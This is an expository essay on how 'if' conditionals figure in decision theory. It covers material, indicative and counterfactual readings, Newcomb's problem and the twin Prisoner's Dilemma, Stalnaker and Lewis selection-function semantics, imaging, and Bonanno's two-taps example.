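# Practical Conditionals in Decision Theory: What "If I Did This, That Would Happen" Means When One Is Choosing

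## What a practical conditional is and why decisions need one

A practical conditional is an "if" sentence that an agent uses to evaluate one of her own options. Its if-clause, or antecedent, describes something she could do, and its main clause, or consequent, describes something she cares about. "If I take a cab, I will be on time" is a practical conditional for anyone wondering whether to take a cab. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what she believes and wants, depends on such sentences. *How to Believe a Conditional* (1993) opens with the remark that agreement about conditionals has proved difficult, and their meaning is still disputed. The disagreement is harmless in most choices, but in a few, two readings of what looks like one sentence lead to opposite acts.

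### An ordinary choice

*Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (Krzyżanowska, 2020) gives the example of a couple running late for a concert, one of whom reflects that if they take a cab, they won't be late. On its own, this thought is little help in deciding whether to take the cab. The fare would be wasted if the bus would also get them there on time, but it may be worth paying if the bus would make them miss the first half. To rank the two options, they need an answer to "what would happen if we did this?" for each. Since they will take only one, one of those answers will be about a journey they don't make.

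Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, describes how an agent generally deliberates. For each available action, she judges that "if I take action a, then the outcome will be x", and she then picks the action whose outcome she likes best. Bonanno also quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who adds that when several people interact, each must consider what the others would do if she acted differently, a requirement that causes considerable difficulty later.

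Decision theorists make the pattern precise with a few terms. An option is an act the agent can choose, and a preference is a comparison between options. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the outcome will come about if she takes the option. The usual advice is to take an option with the highest expected utility.

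That definition depends heavily on the word "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* writes the weight as "P(S if A)", the probability of a state of the world S if one performs an act A, and then discusses how decision theory should interpret this probability.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates how badly reasoning about a choice can go wrong with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are 1 for passing after studying, −8 for failing after studying, 5 for passing without studying, and −2 for failing without studying. She reasons that if she is going to pass, she does better not to study (5 against 1), and that if she is going to fail, she also does better not to study (−2 against −8). She concludes that she should not study. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, which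 means choosing one option over another because it is better in every possible state of the world.

The conclusion is absurd, but her desires are not at fault. She is 90 percent confident that she will pass if she studies and only 20 percent confident that she will pass if she doesn't, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Her mistake was to hold the exam result fixed while she varied the act, which gave her the wrong answer to "what if I didn't study?"

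### Three readings of "if"

Logic textbooks begin with the material conditional, which reads "if A, C" as "either not A, or C", so it is false only when A is true and C is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) illustrates the oddity with the warning "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock". If the hearer doesn't touch the wire, the material conditional is true whether or not the wire was live, and so is the material conditional "if you touch that wire, you will become rich". This seems a poor basis for a theory of choice, since every material conditional that begins "if the agent takes this option" is true when she declines the option. Bonanno replies that an agent who is still deliberating regards each of her options as open.

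The other two readings take their names from grammar. An indicative conditional has the form "if I do A, C will happen", or, about the past, "if A was true, C was true". People usually assess it by adding A to what they already believe and seeing whether C follows. A subjunctive conditional has the form "if I did A, C would happen". Philosophers mostly call it a counterfactual and write it A > C. To assess it, one considers a situation where A is true but that is otherwise suitably similar to the actual one, and asks whether C is also true there. A selection function makes "suitably similar" precise.

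A pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy, which goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams, has become the standard demonstration that these two differ:

- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered should accept the indicative. Someone who also thinks that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone should reject the counterfactual, because without Oswald there would have been no murder that day. Fusco and Mandelkern (2024), in *Conditionals and probabilities*, trace the difference to two probabilities. Given today's knowledge, the probability that someone shot Kennedy, on the condition that Oswald did not, is close to 1. The chance of someone's shooting him, on the condition that Oswald did not, was low. The indicative keeps the known death in place and takes Oswald away.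 The counterfactual goes back to a time before the shots and lets the death itself vary. (Adams's own wording was different, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* he called such sentences justified or unjustified, since he denied that conditionals are true or false at all.)

The material reading does not explain this contrast. If Oswald killed Kennedy, then "if Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "if Oswald did not kill Kennedy, nobody did" are both materially true.

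The name "counterfactual" is a little misleading, because the antecedent need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a speaker who says that Jones would show exactly his present symptoms if he had swallowed arsenic. The speaker may well be arguing that Jones did swallow it. Similarly, a person choosing how to travel can think "if I took the cab, I would be on time" and then take the cab.

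When the question is what to do, it usually makes no difference whether one uses an indicative or a counterfactual. *Indicative Conditionals* describes someone who warns a friend, "If you go in you will get hurt". The friend stays outside, the roof falls in, and the speaker says that the friend would have got hurt if he had gone in. The evidence for the "will" and the "would" is the same. A couple choosing between a cab and a bus can also use either form. The form matters only when the act is evidence for something it does not affect.

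### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that she would take that box alone. The predictor has now left. Its forecasts are correct for 90 percent of people who take one box and 90 percent of people who take both. The agent knows all this and wants only money.

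| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers, who favour taking only the opaque box, weight each outcome by how likely the act indicates it is. If she takes one box, there is a 90 percent probability that the million is there, so that option is worth $900,000 on average. If she takes both, the probability of the million drops to 10 percent, and the option is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

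Two-boxers answer that the million is either in the box or not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. In each column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* strengthens the argument with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent already knows what a well-informed adviser would tell her.

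The student also used dominance reasoning, but used it badly. One-boxers can say that two-boxers repeat her error by ignoring how the probability of the million varies with the act. Two-boxers can say that studying affects the mark, whereas taking the second box doesn't affect what someone put in the first one yesterday. Both sides agree that the student should not have held her exam result fixed, but they disagree about why, and so about whether the contents of the box are like the exam result.

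### The same problem with two people in it

Newcomb's problem has a predictor of a kind nobody has met, and people sometimes dismiss it on that ground. The twin Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure and only human beings in it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a compact version. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way, and neither decision has any causal effect on the other. The agent's own payoffs are these, and her twin's are the mirror image:

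| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The four payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. If the agent is 90 percent confident that her twin will choose as she does, the average payoffs are also the same, at $900,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting. Whatever the twin does, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting.

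The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are one. He started by simplifying Newcomb's story. The agent can take or leave a thousand dollars. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets it. She gets it if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand. Lewis observed that the prediction could even come after her choice, provided her choice has no influence on it. Nobody has to make a prediction either, as long as some process takes place whose result would justify one. A good process would be to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. Another person in the same predicament can also serve as a replica, and is easier to find. The agent then gets her million if and only if the other person leaves their thousand, which is the Prisoner's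 Dilemma.

The replica can be a poor one. Let *a* be the agent's credence that their choices will match if she takes the thousand, and *b* her credence that they will match if she declines it. Her expected payoff is then *b* million dollars if she declines, and $1,000 plus (1 − *a*) million dollars if she takes it. Declining has the higher expected payoff when *a* + *b* is greater than 1.001, so the average of the two credences need only exceed 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

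Lewis concluded that Newcomb problems are "deplorably common in real life", which is a bit hasty, because the tiny threshold comes from the thousand-to-one ratio of the prizes. In a more traditional version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. If utility is measured in years, silence has the higher average only when the agent thinks it more than two-thirds likely that her partner will choose as she does. Some pairs of people meet that standard, but many surely don't. Lewis allowed for this in a note, saying that where the partners are too unlike, taking the thousand is rational on every conception of rationality. Still, his argument shows that a Newcomb problem doesn't need a supernatural predictor.

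In the twin case, the thing outside the agent's influence is a decision by someone who had the same options, rather than a sum of money as in Newcomb's problem. If the twin decided an hour ago, her choice is already a fact, even if no earlier cause determined it. The question "What would she have done if I had cooperated?" is then about a free agent who has already acted.

### Which conditional moves whom

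In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis connected the dispute over Newcomb's problem with the grammar of "if". He wrote that indicative conditionals persuade one-boxers: if I take only the opaque box, I will end up a millionaire, and if I take both, I won't. Counterfactuals persuade two-boxers, including Lewis: if I left the transparent box behind, I would end up with $1,000 less than I will have with both.

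One person can accept all of these sentences. Fusco and Mandelkern put the two questions side by side. What will happen if I take both boxes? I'll make less money. What would happen if I were to take both boxes? I'd make more. This pair closely resembles the Oswald pair. In the indicative, we hold fixed the predictor's known accuracy and let the contents of the box vary with the act, much as we held fixed the known death and let the killer vary in the Oswald indicative. In the counterfactual, we hold the contents fixed and let the predictor be wrong. So the two camps can agree on every fact in the story, and on which sentences to accept, and still disagree about which sentences to act on.

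Lewis added that two-boxers are persuaded only by normal counterfactuals, not by backtracking ones. A backtracking counterfactual implies that something earlier than the act, or causally independent of it, would have been different if the act had been different. "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there" is a backtracking counterfactual, and it favours taking one box. A two-boxer therefore can't rely on the mood of the verb alone and has to say which counterfactuals count and why.

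One-boxers tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, so one might hope to settle the dispute by comparing their winnings. Lewis's "Why Ain'cha Rich?" takes its title from the taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers on these grounds. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there by the time they chose, and that the predictor had set the riches aside for irrational people.

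Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must at least grant that rational choosers could expect to do worse than irrational ones, and he concluded, with regret, that they need not. One-boxers rank acts by how good the outcome is likely to be given the act. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on the million goes to whoever makes the choice that is irrational by this standard. If the agent believes the announcement, that choice has the better likely outcome and is therefore rational by the same standard, so the policy contradicts itself. One-boxers can thus consistently hold that rational choosers never expect to do worse, while two-boxers can consistently hold that they do in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called this a standoff. Neither side can use the payouts alone to give the other a reason it must accept, so the argument returns to the conditionals.

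### Two uses of a name

The philosopher Keith DeRose calls practical conditionals "conditionals of deliberation". Krzyżanowska adopts the phrase for conditionals used in deliberation, and stresses that they can be of many grammatical types. On her basic definition, "if φ, ψ" is a conditional of deliberation for an agent when she can directly influence whether φ is true and may have an interest in whether ψ is. A conditional can meet this definition and still be bad advice. In one of Krzyżanowska's stories, a man sees his friend Charlie at a Maserati dealership and concludes that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he will be able to afford a five-star hotel. But Charlie is short of money, and would be foolish to buy the car in order to afford the hotel.

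"Practical conditional" has a second use in the philosophy of language. Charlow (2014), in *Conditional preferences and practical conditionals*, applies it to sentences of the form "if A, you ought to see to it that B", such as "If you want to go to Harlem, you should take the A-train" or "If the third rail is live, you should avoid it". On his account, such a sentence expresses that B is preferable given A. The act is in the main clause, and the if-clause gives a desire or a circumstance. Krzyżanowska extends her own definition to advice about what to do if one wants something, because she thinks it makes the practical point of the simpler sentences explicit. But the advice about the A-train is good only if a further conditional is true, "If I took the A-train, I would get to Harlem". This conditional has the act in its if-clause, and it is the kind at issue in Newcomb's problem. From here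 on, "practical conditional" means only that kind, which DeRose calls a conditional of deliberation.

Four accounts of these conditionals have serious defenders. Bonanno holds that a model of deliberation needs only the material conditional. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, hold that a rational agent considers counterfactuals, and causal decision theorists who follow them keep the past fixed when assessing one. DeRose holds that the conditionals of deliberation are indicatives. Yudkowsky and Soares let the prediction, or the twin's choice, vary with the agent's own choice even though she causes neither. Three questions divide these accounts. The first is whether a practical conditional states a causal claim, so that "if I did A, C would happen" is true only if doing A would bring C about or would not prevent C from happening anyway. The second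 is whether the probability of such a conditional can differ from the conditional probability of C given A, as the two-boxer needs it to. The third is whether the agent should be sure what her twin would have done had the agent chosen otherwise, when the twin's choice is already a fact and nothing the agent does causes it.

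## How selection functions give these conditionals a meaning and a logic

To argue from one conditional to another, or to give a conditional a probability, one needs to know what makes it true. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, gave the answer from which most later work starts. He first asked how people decide whether to believe a conditional. Suppose a person taking an opinion survey during the Vietnam War has to say whether it is true that the United States will use nuclear weapons if China enters the conflict. Stalnaker set aside the material reading, on which being sure that China will stay out is reason enough to answer "true". He also rejected the view that the conditional reports a connection between its two parts, because someone who thinks the United States will use nuclear weapons whatever China does will answer "true" without seeing any connection.

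Stalnaker took a better method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and extended it to antecedents that one believes to be false. One adds the antecedent to one's beliefs, changes the others only as far as consistency requires, and checks whether the consequent is then true. To define when a conditional is true, rather than when to believe it, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could be. "If A, C" is true when C is true in a world where A is true and that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one.

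People can have evidence about such a world even though nobody can visit it. In Stalnaker's example, an employee wonders what would have happened if he had asked for a raise yesterday. The boss in the world he has in mind has the same habits, and the same history up to yesterday, as the actual boss. The employee can therefore learn about that world by asking the boss's secretary what mood the boss was in.

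### The conditions on the selection function

A selection function f takes a proposition A and a world w and returns a world f(A, w). The conditional A > C is true at w exactly when C is true at f(A, w). The underlying idea is that a conditional is about the world that would obtain if its antecedent were true. Fusco and Mandelkern remark that this idea feels trivial, but it yields a substantial logic once f has to meet a few conditions.

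Success requires A to be true at f(A, w). Without this condition, "if snow is white, snow is white" could be false.

Centering requires f(A, w) to be w whenever A is true at w, because the selected world should resemble w as closely as A allows, and no other world resembles w as closely as w does.

Uniqueness requires f to return a single world. This explains how people deny conditionals. Someone who disagrees with "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" says that if he were alive, we would be in it, which keeps the antecedent and negates the consequent. That reply makes sense if both speakers are talking about a single world, because the consequent is either true or false there. Uniqueness therefore gives conditional excluded middle: for any possible A, either A > C or A > not-C.

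Reciprocity requires f(A, w) and f(B, w) to be the same world if B is true at f(A, w) and A is true at f(B, w). Otherwise the choice among A-worlds and the choice among B-worlds would rank these two worlds in opposite orders of closeness to w. For example, suppose Ann would take her bicycle if she caught the early train, and would catch the early train if she took her bicycle. Then whatever else would happen if she caught the train would also happen if she took the bicycle.

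If the antecedent A is impossible, f has no ordinary world to return. Stalnaker therefore added an absurd world, in which every sentence is true, including contradictions. f may return this world only when A is impossible, because a consistent supposition should never lead to a contradiction. An agent's options are all possible, so the absurd world plays almost no part in deliberation.

*Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (Flaminio, Godo and Rosella, 2025) lists the logical law that goes with each condition. For example, f satisfies success exactly when A > A is always true, and it satisfies uniqueness exactly when conditional excluded middle holds. So a philosopher who dislikes one of the laws can see which condition to give up. Keeping all the conditions gives the logic known as C2.

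### A model with four worlds

Newcomb's problem has two acts and two states of the opaque box, so four worlds are enough to model it. If the agent takes both boxes, the conditions on f leave open which world f should select to determine what would have happened if she had taken only one. Here are two ways to choose that world.

The first keeps the contents of the box fixed. If the agent takes both boxes and the million is there, f selects the world where she takes one box and the million is there. If the box is empty, f selects the world where she takes one box and it is empty.

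The second keeps fixed whether the predictor is right. If the agent takes both boxes and the opaque box is empty, the predictor was right, so f selects the world where she takes one box and the predictor is still right. In that world, the box contains the million. If she takes both and the opaque box contains the million, the predictor was wrong, so f selects a world where she takes one box and the predictor is still wrong. In that world, the box is empty.

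Both selections can satisfy every condition above, since each fits a ranking of the four worlds that puts the starting world first. The next table gives the truth value of "if she takes one box, the million is there" in each world, under the material reading and under each selection.

| World | What she takes | Opaque box | Material conditional | Contents kept fixed | Predictor's success kept fixed |
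|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | One box | Million | True | True | True |
| w2 | One box | Empty | False | False | False |
| w3 | Both boxes | Million | True | True | False |
| w4 | Both boxes | Empty | True | False | True |

Centering guarantees that the three columns agree in the first two rows. Suppose that A > C is true at w. If A is false at w, the material conditional is true. If A is true at w, then f(A, w) is w, so C is true at w and the material conditional is also true. So A > C entails the material conditional.

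Centering gives a second entailment, from A and C together to A > C. If A and C are both true at w, then f(A, w) is w, where C is true, so A > C is true at w. So wherever the agent takes the option, A > C and the material conditional both have the same truth value as C. They can differ only at worlds where she does not take it, and there the material conditional is always true.

The same reasoning applies to any two selection functions, so watching people open boxes can't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. When someone takes one box and finds the million, all three readings of the conditional are true. When someone takes both and finds the opaque box empty, the two selections give different results for what she would have found had she taken one, and the contents of the boxes don't show which is correct.

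### Inferences that stop being valid

Several familiar patterns of inference are valid for the material conditional but not for A > C, because different antecedents can select different worlds.

Strengthening the antecedent, the inference from A > C to (A and B) > C, is invalid. Stalnaker observed that a match might light if someone struck it, but not if someone soaked it overnight first. Lewis's *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility* (1973) gives an example closer to a decision. If I had shirked my duty, no harm would have followed. If you had shirked yours as well, harm would have followed. If we had both shirked but a third person had done far more than their duty, no harm would have followed. All three can be true, because the closest world where I shirk is one where you still do your duty, and the closest world where we both shirk is further away.

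When an agent describes an option, she should therefore put everything she is choosing into the antecedent before asking what would follow. The couple who would be on time if they took a cab might be late if they took a cab and stopped for flowers.

Transitivity is the inference from A > B and B > C to A > C. Stalnaker's counterexample is about J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving FBI director. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would be a communist. If he were a communist, he would be a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would be a traitor. In the closest world where Hoover is a communist, he is still an American official, but in the closest world where he was born a Russian, he is not.

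If these conditionals were transitive, strengthening the antecedent would be valid. Since (A and B) > A is always true, A > C would then imply (A and B) > C.

Planners often chain conditionals together, and a more careful form of chaining is valid. From A > B and (A and B) > C, one may infer A > C. By the first premise, the selected A-world is also a B-world. The world selected for "A and B" is an A-world, so by reciprocity the two are the same world, and by the second premise C is true there. A planner can add further steps as long as the antecedent of each new conditional includes all the earlier suppositions.

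Contraposition, the inference from A > C to not-C > not-A, is invalid, and the four worlds contain a counterexample. Suppose the agent takes one box and the million is there, as in w1. Then "if she takes one box, the million is there" is true. The contrapositive is "if the million were not there, she would take both boxes". But she can't see into the box, and changing its contents while keeping her choice the same leads to w2, where she takes one box and gets nothing, so the contrapositive is false. Modus tollens remains valid because A > C entails the material conditional, which together with not-C entails not-A.

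### Lewis's objection to a single closest world

Lewis agreed that a counterfactual is about the closest worlds where its antecedent is true, but he thought it implausible that there is always exactly one closest world. For example, the composer Bizet was French and the composer Verdi was Italian. Among the worlds where they are compatriots, one where both are French may be just as close to ours as one where both are Italian. Lewis proposed that A > C is true when C is true at every closest A-world. It is then true that if they had been compatriots, they would both have been French or both have been Italian. But it is false that they would both have been French and also false that they would not both have been French, so conditional excluded middle fails.

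English usage gives some support to each side. The main evidence for the principle, which Todd, Rabern and Schwarz examine in *Illusions of Commutativity*, is that speakers seem to treat "it is not the case that if A, C would happen" as equivalent to "if A, C would not happen". Lewis admitted that his verdicts on Bizet and Verdi sound bad in ordinary English for this reason. But he pointed out that we can also deny that Bizet would have been Italian by saying that he might not have been. If that really negates the "would" conditional, "if A, might C" means the same as "not (A > not-C)", and uniqueness then makes it equivalent to A > C whenever A is possible. That can't be right, since a coin that might have landed heads if tossed isn't necessarily one that would have. A defender of uniqueness has to give "might" some other meaning, perhaps that the speaker can't rule the outcome out.

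Stalnaker later responded to the problem of ties by allowing more than one selection function (Cantwell 2012, *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*). Each function still selects a single world, but some break the tie in favor of France and others in favor of Italy. A conditional is determinately true if true on every admissible function, determinately false if false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. This method, called supervaluation, comes from Bas van Fraassen. It is indeterminate whether Bizet and Verdi would have been French, but "either they would have been French or they would not have been" is true on every function, so conditional excluded middle still holds.

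Lewis had considered this supervaluationist compromise himself. On both his theory and the compromise, a counterfactual is true exactly when its consequent is true at all the closest worlds where its antecedent is true. They disagree only when the consequent is true at some of those worlds but not all, in which case the counterfactual is false on Lewis's theory and indeterminate on the compromise. The compromise therefore seems to handle ties well, though it doesn't address "might" counterfactuals. The choice between the two theories also affects expected utility because, as Cantwell points out, on Lewis's truth condition the probabilities of the separate outcomes need not add up to the probability that one of them would occur.

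Lewis's second objection was that there may be no closest world at all. Suppose he were over seven feet tall. For any height above seven feet, there is a smaller one, still above seven feet, that is closer to his actual height, so no world in which he is over seven feet tall is the closest. The limit assumption is that this never happens. To do without it, Lewis counted A > C as true if, within some degree of similarity to the actual world, there are A-worlds and C is true at all of them.

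Stalnaker answered a similar example, about a line one inch long, by saying that if every difference in length matters, it is inappropriate to suppose that the line is longer than an inch. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, in *Is Stalnaker's Semantics Complete?*, replies that in such a context it sounds fine to say that if the line were longer than an inch, it would be too long for our purposes. Kocurek seems right, but the difficulty arises only when there are infinitely many worlds, and a model of a decision with finitely many acts and states doesn't have them.

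### How much of the logic has a complete set of rules

A set of axioms and rules is complete if it proves every valid sentence. C2 is complete for sentences built from "and", "or", "not" and the conditional. In 1970 Stalnaker and the philosopher Richmond Thomason published a version with the quantifiers "every" and "some", and their proof seemed to show that this version is complete too.

Their proof used selection functions that take sentences as inputs, whereas Stalnaker's theory uses functions that take propositions, which he identified with sets of worlds. Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss (2026), in *Incompleteness in Quantified Conditional Logic*, argue that the difference matters for decision theory, among other things. An account of rational action should also cover agents without language, so its conditionals can't depend on which sentences someone can form. They then prove that the 1970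 logic is not the logic of any class of models in which the selection function takes propositions.

A second paper by the same three philosophers, *Stalnaker's Logical Problem of Conditionals is Unsolvable* (2026), shows that no further axioms could repair the logic. Their proof builds arithmetic inside it. They pick a property F and rank objects by how close the nearest world is in which each object has F. One object comes before another if, supposing that at least one of them had F, the second would not have it. Eight axioms then make the ranked objects behave like the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition and multiplication. Each sentence of arithmetic corresponds to a sentence about conditionals that is valid exactly when the arithmetical sentence is true. No mechanical procedure can list all the truths of arithmetic, so none can list all the valid sentences of this logic. The proof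 requires uniqueness and reciprocity, and the paper leaves open whether weaker theories of conditionals escape the result.

Both papers confirm that C2 without quantifiers still proves every valid sentence. All the inferences discussed above belong to that part of the logic, so the new results do not affect them. An older limitation concerns arguments with infinitely many premises. Kocurek describes an infinite series of premises that together imply there is always a closer world. The limit assumption makes them jointly impossible, but any finite number of them can be true together, so no finite proof can derive the contradiction. This problem does not arise for an agent who reasons from a finite list of premises.

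### Indicatives and counterfactuals in one theory

Stalnaker meant his truth condition to cover indicatives as well as counterfactuals. He compared "if" to words like "all". "All's well that ends well" has one meaning, but what a speaker claims with it depends on which things they have in mind. Likewise, the conditional has one meaning, and the context supplies the selection function.

In 1975 Stalnaker added a rule that distinguishes indicatives from counterfactuals. People in a conversation take some things for granted, and only some possible worlds are compatible with those assumptions. The world selected for an indicative should be one of these if possible, but the world selected for a counterfactual need not be. In the Oswald pair, everyone takes Kennedy's murder for granted, so the world selected for the indicative must be one where someone killed him, while the world selected for the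 counterfactual can be one where nobody did.

The same rule applies to the four worlds if we change the story so that everyone takes the predictor to be infallible, which leaves only w1 and w4 in the set. Suppose the agent takes both boxes and the opaque box is empty. The indicative "if she takes one box, the million is there" is true, because it has to select w1, the only world in the set where she takes one box. The counterfactual can select w2, where she takes one box and the opaque box is empty, and then it is false. With a 90 percent predictor, all four worlds stay in the set, and the rule alone doesn't determine which one to select.

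Cantwell distinguishes the two forms differently. On his view, an indicative is about the possibilities that are still open, whatever anyone knows, and a subjunctive can also be about possibilities that are no longer open. The two forms usually agree about the future, because many futures are still open, but they can disagree about the past, because only one past is. If the opaque box is already empty, it is empty in every open possibility, so the indicative about taking one box is false. Stalnaker's rule and Cantwell's can therefore assign opposite truth values to the same indicative, although both rely on selection functions.

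### Imaging and conditioning

An agent who is unsure which world is actual can also use a selection function to suppose that she will take an option. The usual way to revise credences is to condition on A, which means setting the credence of every world where A is false to zero and scaling up the rest in proportion until they add up to 1. Lewis introduced another method, imaging. To image on A, she moves all her credence in each world w to f(A, w). By centering, each world where A is true keeps its credence, and it also gains the credence of any world where A is false for which f selects it.

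Suppose that in Newcomb's problem an undecided agent gives each act a credence of 0.5. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time about each act, so her credences in the four worlds are as shown in the second column below. The other columns show how she would revise them on the supposition that she takes one box.

| World | Initial credence | Conditioning | Imaging, contents kept fixed | Imaging, predictor's success kept fixed |
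|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1: one box, million | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| w2: one box, empty | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| w3: both boxes, million | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w4: both boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing doubles the first two credences, because one-boxing had a credence of 0.5. Imaging on one-boxing with the contents fixed moves the 0.05 from w3 to w1 and the 0.45 from w4 to w2, so the million has a probability of 0.5. Imaging on taking both boxes gives the same probability, because no credence moves between worlds where the box is full and worlds where it is empty.

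When f keeps the predictor's success fixed, imaging gives the same result as conditioning only because the predictor is equally reliable about both acts. If it were right about 95 percent of one-boxers and 85 percent of two-boxers, conditioning on one-boxing would give the million a probability of 0.95, while imaging would still give 0.90, the predictor's overall success rate.

After imaging on A, the probability of C equals the agent's initial credence in A > C. This is because it is the total credence she initially gave to worlds w for which C is true at f(A, w), and those are the worlds where A > C is true. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, Lewis also proved that, conversely, if the probability of a conditional always equals the probability of its consequent after some suitable revision on its antecedent, then the conditional has Stalnaker's truth condition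 for some way of selecting worlds.

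## The view that the material conditional is enough

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is 99 percent sure that she will take both boxes. Read as a material conditional, "if I take one box, I get the million" means "either I don't take one box, or I get the million". She is 99 percent sure that she won't take one box, so she must be at least 99 percent sure of the conditional. The same is true of "if I take one box, I get nothing". If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, her credences in the two conditionals are 0.999 and 0.991. These hardly differ, even though she thinks that if she takes only one box, she is nine times as likely to get the million as to get nothing.

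An agent's credence in the material conditional "if A, C" is 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(C given A)). As P(A) shrinks, this approaches 1 whatever C is. An agent who is nearly certain she won't take an option will therefore be nearly certain of both "if I take it, I will be rich" and "if I take it, I will be ruined".

Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when it is true only because its antecedent is false. For example, the material conditional "if you touch that wire, you will become rich" is vacuously true if you don't touch the wire.

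### Aumann's substantive conditionals

Aumann concluded that decision theory needs more than the material conditional. He wrote, in a passage that Bonanno quotes, that nobody can discuss decision making without "substantive conditionals and counterfactuals", since choosing means considering what would happen if one did something one doesn't actually do. A substantive conditional is not automatically true when its antecedent is false.

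Aumann's own work on games suggests that we can do without some of these conditionals. In the centipede game, Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. If Ann stops at once, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If she passes and Bob stops, she gets 1 and he gets 4. If both pass and Ann then stops, she gets 4 and he gets 3, and so on up to a fixed last move. The payoffs grow, but a player who passes always loses 1 if the other stops next. The usual argument works backward. Bob would stop at the last move, so Ann would stop just before it, and so on back to Ann's first move. Since Ann then stops at once, nearly every step of the argument is about a point in the game that no one will reach.

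Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998) gives a proof without those steps. It assumes only that the players will choose rationally at the points they do reach, and that this is common knowledge at the start, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the latest point they could reach on that assumption isn't the first, whoever moves just before it knows that the game will end at the next move and that stopping now would pay more. A rational player would then stop, and the later point would not be reached. So the latest point they could reach is the first, and Ann stops at once.

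In other games this weaker assumption isn't always enough, as Aumann acknowledged. Even in his proof, a player counts as rational only if he knows of no other choice that would have given him a higher payoff. That still requires comparing his choice with an option he doesn't take, as every agent must.

Substantive conditionals are also hard to interpret, and a theory of choice that could avoid them would avoid a good deal of dispute. Aumann proved that players will follow backward induction if it is common knowledge that they would choose rationally even at points they never reach, but Stalnaker proved that they need not. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* traces the conflict to two interpretations of "if the player were to reach this point".

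### Bob and the two taps

Bonanno offers such a theory. In his main example, Bob is in a hotel bathroom in Italy and wants a hot shower. The right tap is marked "c" and the left tap has no label. Bob assumes that "c" stands for "cold", so he expects hot water from the left tap. But "c" stands for *caldo*, which means "hot" in Italian.

Each possible world in Bonanno's model specifies an environment, an act and an outcome. The environment here is the plumbing, so there are four worlds:

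| World | Left pipe, right pipe | Tap Bob turns on | Water he gets | "If left, hot" | "If right, cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Cold, hot | Left | Cold | False | True |
| β | Hot, cold | Left | Hot | True | True |
| γ | Hot, cold | Right | Cold | True | True |
| δ | Cold, hot | Right | Hot | True | False |

The last two columns give the truth values of the material conditionals. A world is accessible to Bob if it fits everything he believes, and he believes a sentence when it is true at every accessible world. Since he is wrong about the plumbing, only β and γ are accessible. Both conditionals are true at both worlds, so Bob believes that the left tap will give hot water and that the right tap will give cold. He prefers hot water, so it is rational for him to turn on the left tap. The actual world will then be α, and he will get a cold shower, but only because he was wrong about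 the plumbing.

Vacuous truth does no harm here because Bonanno assumes that the agent considers it possible that she will take any of the available acts (assumption A1). If β were the only accessible world, Bob would be certain not to turn on the right tap, so he would believe both "if right, cold" and "if right, hot". A1 requires that a world like γ, where he does turn it on, also be accessible. Since "if right, hot" is false at γ, Bob does not believe it.

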